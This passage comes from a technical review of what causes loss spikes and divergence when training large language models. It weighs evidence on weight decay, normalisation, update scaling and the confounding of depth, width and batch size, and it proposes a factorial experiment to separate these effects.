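Li and colleagues first tested the idea in small networks that classify handwritten digits. Stronger weight decay made spikes more pronounced in networks with normalisation but caused none in networks without it. In further tests of small networks, with 100 seeds per setting, 606 of 615 instabilities came after a layer's weights had fallen below the predicted length.

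They then trained a 187-million-parameter transformer on 100 billion tokens with weight decay of 0, 0.5 and 1. Spikes were more frequent at each higher value. In a smaller transformer, the direction of steepest curvature lay mostly in the feed-forward weights, so they exempted those weights from decay in the larger model. With that change, the larger model had fewer spikes and a lower training loss.

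The theory doesn't strictly apply to transformers, because the shortcut carries each layer's input around the normalisation. The team doesn't claim that its formula predicts when a transformer will fail. The transformer runs also used a β₂ of 0.999, which can cause spikes by itself, and weight decay values of 0.5 and 1, which are high. The runs show that weight decay can change the spike rate at a fixed model size, but not that it does so at the settings of a typical large run.

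### Changing the normalisation or the size of updates

Two studies from late 2026 tested interventions in models with more than a billion parameters. *KiteNorm* (Trochelmann, Movahedi et al., 2026) returned to the less stable post-norm design. It normalises each sub-layer's input as well as the sum of its output and the shortcut, divides each sub-layer's output by 2L, and adds a penalty to the loss whenever the variance of the shortcut vector exceeds 1.

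They compared it with a standard pre-norm design in 16-layer models with 1.3 billion parameters. The table gives perplexity on held-out text.

| Peak learning rate | KiteNorm | Pre-norm | Stability of the pre-norm model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0002 | 17.4 | 16.0 | no spikes reported |
| 0.0005 | 15.3 | 15.5 | no spikes reported |
| 0.001 | 14.9 | 16.0 | spikes |
| 0.002 | 15.1 | 15.7 | spikes |
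| 0.005 | 16.1 | diverged | diverged |

KiteNorm had no spikes at any of the five rates. The penalty seems to matter most in long, deep runs. At a rate of 0.005, a 96-layer model diverged late in training without the penalty but not with it.

*EnergyCal* (Fujitake, 2026) addresses spikes in a 4-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained with Muon at a batch size of 131,072 tokens. In such a model, an expert may receive no tokens at a given step, but momentum from earlier steps still changes its weights. EnergyCal measures the size of each expert's update after Muon has rescaled it, and shrinks the update further if that size is below a reference value.

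With the same learning rate and weight decay, shrinking small updates cut the number of spike episodes per run, averaged over three seeds, from 11.7 to 3.0 or 1.7, depending on how strong the shrinking was. The updates shrank by only 3% to 4% on average, and Fujitake didn't test whether shrinking every expert update by that amount would work as well. Shrinking updates for a single step just before two spikes didn't prevent either, so any benefit probably builds up over many steps.

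Fujitake also tested MuonH, a variant that holds each weight matrix at its initial size. It had 37 spike episodes per run, so shrinking weight matrices can't be the only cause of spikes. EnergyCal reduced the number to 3, but those runs also used twice the learning rate.

### Whether these causes act more often at scale

These experiments show that loss spikes don't require a large model, great depth or batches of millions of tokens. But the same causes might still act more often in larger models, in which case size would remain a useful predictor.

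The DeepMind team found that gradients shrink as models grow, and larger batches remove noise that would otherwise keep Adam's second moment, and therefore its divisor, from falling. Both effects should make it easier for the divisor to decay until training becomes unstable, but no one has measured how often this happens at different sizes.

Chen and colleagues found that, with AdamW, their 162-million-parameter model failed to recover from spikes at learning rates of 0.21 and above. Their 404-million-parameter model failed to recover at 0.175 and above, one step lower on their grid of learning rates. At a rate of 0.15, with five seeds at each size, spikes made up 0.088% of training steps for the smaller model and 0.085% for the larger.

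They also found that longer training made slow divergence worse. This may not put the largest models at greater risk, because in the K2-Horizon family the 3.7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 5,900 tokens per parameter, and the flagship on only about 40.

In the KiteNorm experiments, a 16-layer pre-norm model with 1 billion parameters diverged at a learning rate of 0.005, while a 12-layer model a quarter as wide trained at 0.01 on the same dataset. Depth can't explain the difference, because a 96-layer model of the narrower width also trained at 0.01. The 1-billion-parameter model also had a batch eight times as big and a learning rate that stayed constant after warm-up, so width, batch size or the schedule could be responsible.

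## Why the three effects are hard to separate

In most of the evidence, including that last comparison, several factors changed at once, so their effects can't be separated.

The table compares ten studies by design. "Worse" means that instability grew as the factor grew.

| Study | Parameters | What varied | What stayed fixed | Outcome | Larger size | More depth | Larger batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
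| Molybog and colleagues, 2023 | 7 to 546 billion | depth, width, batch, learning rate, mostly together | β₁, β₂, ε | spikes, judged by eye | worse | worse | confounded |
| Wortsman and colleagues, 2023 | up to 4.8 billion | depth, width, batch, one at a time | total text | learning-rate sensitivity | worse | worse, faster than width | no effect |
| Takase and colleagues, 2023 | 0.35 to 13 billion | width, then everything | depth and batch in the two smaller models | spikes, judged by eye | worse with width | confounded | confounded |
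| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 0.48 to 5.2 billion | depth, width | learning rate before adjustment for width | divergence over 20 seeds | little effect from width | worse | not tested |
| Ramasinghe and colleagues, 2026 | 0.64 to 3 billion | depth | learning rate | curvature, divergence | confounded | worse | not tested |
| *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*, 2025 | up to 1.8 billion | depth, batch | not stated | spikes | not tested | worse | later spikes |
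| Cohen and colleagues, 2022 | small networks | batch | learning rate | preconditioned curvature | not tested | not tested | worse |
| Marek and colleagues, 2025 | mostly 30 million | batch | total text | final loss | not tested | not tested | harder to tune |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 28 million to 1.4 billion | size, precision, normalisation | training recipe | spikes, late divergence | similar share of spikes | not tested | later divergence |
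| *K2-Horizon*, 2026 | 0.9 to 375 billion | depth, width, sparsity, learning rate, together | β₂, and batch in four models | spike episodes, rollbacks | no steady trend | no steady trend | confounded |

None of these teams varied one factor alone at a fixed learning rate and counted spikes in a model with more than two billion parameters. Meta's 30B and 65B models come closest, but their learning rates differed.

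### Size is depth and width combined

For a dense model, N ≈ 12 × L × d², so

log N = log 12 + log L + 2 log d

A model's depth L and width d determine its size N, so a statistical fit that includes all three has no unique solution. An increase in risk of one unit per doubling of N gives exactly the same predictions as an increase of one unit per doubling of L plus two per doubling of d.

Meta's 65B model has 80 layers of width 8,192. A model with 20 layers of width 16,384 would have the same 64 billion parameters. If depth causes instability, the 20-layer model should be much safer, but if only size matters, the two should be equally risky. Size alone can therefore predict the risk only if doubling the width is exactly as risky as quadrupling the depth. The noisy-data experiments are evidence against that equivalence, though they used lower learning rates at larger widths.

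Mixture-of-experts models are an exception because adding experts raises the total parameter count without changing depth, width or the number of active parameters. The K2 Team trained six-layer models of width 256 with 4 to 128 experts, two of them active per token. The best learning rate showed no steady trend as the number of experts grew, and it was 0.0075 for both the sparsest model and a dense one. That suggests total size has little effect of its own, but batch size and training length also varied, and the team studied loss, not spikes.

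### Labs scale everything at once

Meta's four runs are an example of strong confounding. The table lists the base-2 logarithm of each setting, so a width of 8,192 appears as 13.

| Run | Depth | Width | Batch (samples) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 5.00 | 12.00 | 11 |
| 30B | 5.17 | 13.00 | 13 |
| 65B | 6.32 | 13.00 | 13 |
| 546B | 6.75 | 14.32 | 16 |

The correlation between two columns is the sum of the products of their deviations from their means, divided by the square root of the product of their summed squared deviations:

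width and batch size: 5.89 / √(2.72 × 12.75) = 0.999

depth and batch size: 4.45 / √(2.22 × 12.75) = 0.84

Across the four runs, batch size grew slightly faster than the square of the width. Width explains 99.8% of the variation in batch size, so no analysis of these runs could separate their effects. Depth varied a little more independently, but nearly all of that independence comes from the step between 30B and 65B. Even if the three were uncorrelated, four runs would be too few to estimate the three effects. A statistical model with a baseline and one effect each for depth, width and batch size has four unknowns, so it would fit almost any four outcomes perfectly.

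Larger models usually train on more text, and a larger batch lets more machines share the work, so labs have good reasons to increase model size and batch size together. Takase and colleagues, for example, raised the batch size and the number of updates for their 13B model to make its training more realistic.

Sometimes a formula ties batch size to model size. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) scales batch size with the square root of width when moving settings to a larger model. The K2 Team's small-scale tests of batch size scaled the batch with the square root of the amount of training text, which grew with the parameter count. At a fixed depth of 61 layers, that made batch size proportional to width.

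Designs also change from one generation to the next. Meta's 2023 models used ReLU activations and learned position embeddings, while the K2-Horizon models use SwiGLU and rotary embeddings. Even the 3.7B and 7B K2-Horizon models, which look like a clean test of width, differ in their normalisation groups and in their feed-forward blocks, which are four times the model's width in the 3.7B and three times in the 7B.

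### Learning rates fall as models grow

The K2 Team lowered the learning rate η in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of active parameters. With N in billions, η√N stays between 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ and 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ for all six models. The logarithms of N and η have a correlation of −0.99, so in this family an effect of active size can't be separated from an effect of learning rate.

Lowering the learning rate η for larger models could hide a real effect of size. Adam's stability threshold is 38/η, so if a model with 100 times as many active parameters uses a learning rate 10 times lower, its threshold is 10 times higher. If its preconditioned curvature were also 10 times higher, both models would be equally close to instability, and size would seem not to matter. If curvature grew less, the larger model would look safer.

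Weight decay makes the effects harder to separate. At each step, AdamW as usually implemented shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting. The 3.7B and 32B models both used a setting of 0.06, but the 32B had a lower learning rate, so decay alone would take about 111,000 steps to shrink its weights by a factor of e, against 42,000 for the 3.7B. Li and colleagues found more spikes with stronger weight decay, so the weaker decay may also have reduced spikes in the larger model.

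Meta's learning rates fell too, but η√N was nearly the same for the three largest runs, at 5.4, 4.8 and 4.7 × 10⁻⁴. If 1/√N is the right correction, learning rate doesn't explain why the 30B run was stable and the 546B run wasn't. The 7B run had a much lower η√N, at 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, so its stability is weaker evidence that small models are stable.

#### What recent scaling rules change

Recent work gives more detailed rules. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, tuned models with 50 million parameters and reused the settings in runs with about 600 times as much compute. For the main weight matrices, their rule is

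learning rate ∝ (1/width) × depth^(α − 1) × √(batch size / total tokens)

They also multiply each layer's output by depth^(−α), where α is between ½ and 1. With α = ½, the learning rate falls as 1/(d√L), which is equivalent to the K2 Team's 1/√N for models whose layers keep the same proportions. With α = 1, the learning rate doesn't depend on depth, but going from 24 to 96 layers makes each layer's contribution four times smaller. Both choices let the team reuse a learning rate across depths. Adding layers while keeping everything else the same can therefore mean different things, depending on whether the experimenter shrinks each layer's output.

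Changing the batch size affects even more settings. If the batch quadruples and the total text stays the same, the rule doubles the learning rate and weight decay, halves ε, and quadruples both 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂. β₁ then drops from its usual 0.9 to 0.6, and β₂ from 0.95 to 0.80. Adam's threshold, (2 + 2β₁) / ((1 − β₁)η), would be 9.5 times lower. Someone who follows the rule and someone who changes only the batch size could easily reach opposite conclusions about how batch size affects stability.

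These rules aim for a low final loss rather than a given margin of safety. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a learning-rate rule for deeper networks and presents less compute for tuning as its main benefit. Low loss and a margin of safety can require different learning rates. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), the best learning rate under the standard set-up shifted less with depth than with width. A team that tunes for loss may therefore lower the rate enough to keep a wider model stable but not a deeper one, which could partly explain why depth looks more dangerous.

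Keeping β₁ and β₂ the same doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Tang and colleagues studied the loss |x|ⁿ with n above 2 and found a stability boundary where (1 − β₂)/(1 − β₁) equals 2(n − 2)/n. With the usual β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, this ratio is 0.5. The boundary is at 0.4 for n = 2.5 and 0.67 for n = 3, so the same settings fall on opposite sides of it for the two losses. This could also happen with small and large models if their losses have different shapes.

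### Small models at high learning rates

Small models tend to train smoothly at normal learning rates, so researchers raise the rate until training becomes unstable. The DeepMind sweeps went up to 0.3, about 2,100 times the rate of the K2-Horizon flagship. Adam's stability threshold is 127 at that rate, compared with 271,000 at the flagship's.

The change in learning rate can affect which failure happens first. Adam's divisor can't fall below ε, so a parameter with curvature a has a preconditioned curvature of at most a/ε. If we treat each parameter separately, which is a simplification, a parameter can never cross the threshold of 38/η if a is below 38ε/η. At the learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ in Meta's largest run, any parameter with curvature below 0.019 is under this limit and can freeze without overshooting, as Meta's theory requires. At a rate of 0.3, the limit is 15,000 times lower. A parameter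 with curvature 0.001 would then overshoot long before its gradients faded to ε, so an experiment on the small model would test a different mechanism.

Wortsman and colleagues found failures that depend on size in different ways. Without query-key normalisation, attention logits blew up at lower learning rates in larger models. Without weight decay, the drift in output scores that the z-loss prevents appeared at every size. In the larger models they tested, weight decay was also enough to stop this drift. An experimenter who provoked only the drift would conclude that larger models are no riskier.

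The measured effect of model size also depends partly on the length of the warm-up. In DeepMind's experiments, a longer warm-up reduced sensitivity to the learning rate most clearly in the larger models, which were unstable at a learning rate of 0.3 without a long one.

Small-scale substitutes have still helped researchers find remedies. Query-key normalisation, for example, worked both in the DeepMind models and in Marin's 32-billion-parameter run. Ranking the causes is harder than finding a remedy that works in both settings, because the causes must also have the same relative strength in both.

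### Large runs happen once

Spikes are rare even in unstable runs. The K2-Horizon flagship had one accepted episode per 2,500 steps in its first phase, and the 36B-A4B model had one per 37,000 steps. The 36B-A4B model's count of 30 episodes over the whole run has a statistical uncertainty of about ±5, even if the spikes are independent.

Spikes often aren't independent, as the repeated spikes near step 199,500 of the flagship's first phase show. The 7B model had 403 accepted episodes and the 3.7B had 225, a difference of 178. If spikes were independent, the standard deviation of that difference would be 25, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If they came in bursts of ten, it would be 79, and the gap would be only about 2.2 standard deviations. Variation between seeds would increase the standard deviation further, and each model has only one run.

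Rollbacks also affect the measured rate of instability. In the steps kept after rollbacks, the flagship's first phase and the 7B model look almost equally unstable, with 40 and 37 episodes per 100,000 steps. Including the discarded steps raises the rates to 127 and 46, but the flagship's total then includes many repeats of the same problem.

### An experiment that could separate them

A team could break the confounding by training every combination of three depths, three widths and three batch sizes. For example:

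| Factor | Values |
| --- | --- |
| Layers | 12, 24, 48 |
| Width | 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 |
| Batch (million tokens) | 1, 4, 16 |

The 27 combinations range from 0.15 to 9.7 billion parameters. The correlation between the logarithms of any two factors is exactly zero, compared with 0.999 for width and batch size in Meta's runs.

The learning rate needs the most care. The team would have to find each combination's highest stable rate by trial, because measuring curvature wouldn't be enough to set it. Cohen and colleagues found that preconditioned curvature tends to climb towards the threshold whatever the rate. Starting from a range of 0.0001 to 0.1, four runs that each halve the range on a logarithmic scale would locate the limit to within a factor of about 1.5.

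The K2 Team's rule keeps the same safety margin at every size if the limit falls as 1/(d√L). If the limit instead falls as 1/(dL), going from 36 layers to 64 cuts the margin by a quarter, and the rule is too loose for deep models.

The team would then train each combination with five seeds at half its own learning-rate limit, to see whether depth, width or batch size still affects the number of spikes once the limit is accounted for. Training all 27 combinations at the same learning rate, with five more seeds each, would show the total effect of each factor. The full design would take 27 × (4 + 5 + 5) = 378 runs.

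Every run would need the same detector, with no rollbacks. A z-score depends on how noisy the loss is, so the program should compute the detector's loss on a fixed million tokens from every batch. The models should also share one design, with query-key normalisation, normalisation gains and a 32-bit output layer, to remove causes of instability unrelated to scale. β₂ could stay at 0.95, since testing a second value would double the work.

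At the 3.7B K2-Horizon model's rate of 20 episodes per 100,000 steps, a 20,000-step run would have about four episodes. Each depth appears in nine combinations with five seeds each, so it would have about 180 episodes at each learning-rate setting. That is enough to detect a doubling of the rate, but only just if spikes come in bursts of ten.

Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. By that measure, all 378 runs together would use a little under a fifth of the compute of the K2 Team's single 32B pre-training run. That is a lot for a university but not for a large lab.

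A smaller experiment could use only the lowest and highest value of each factor, which needs 8 combinations and 112 runs, but it couldn't show where between those values instability begins. To tune its learning rate, the MIST team instead fitted a formula for loss to 138 runs. This used 4,760 GPU-hours, and the team estimated that an exhaustive grid would take at least ten times as many. A smooth formula suits loss better than stability, because training can fail abruptly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe "cliffs" where a small change in settings makes training diverge.

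The full grid's main weakness is that its runs are short, whereas Meta's worst instability came around step 150,000. For each seed, extending the eight extreme combinations to 200,000 steps would use about 6% as much compute as the 32B run.
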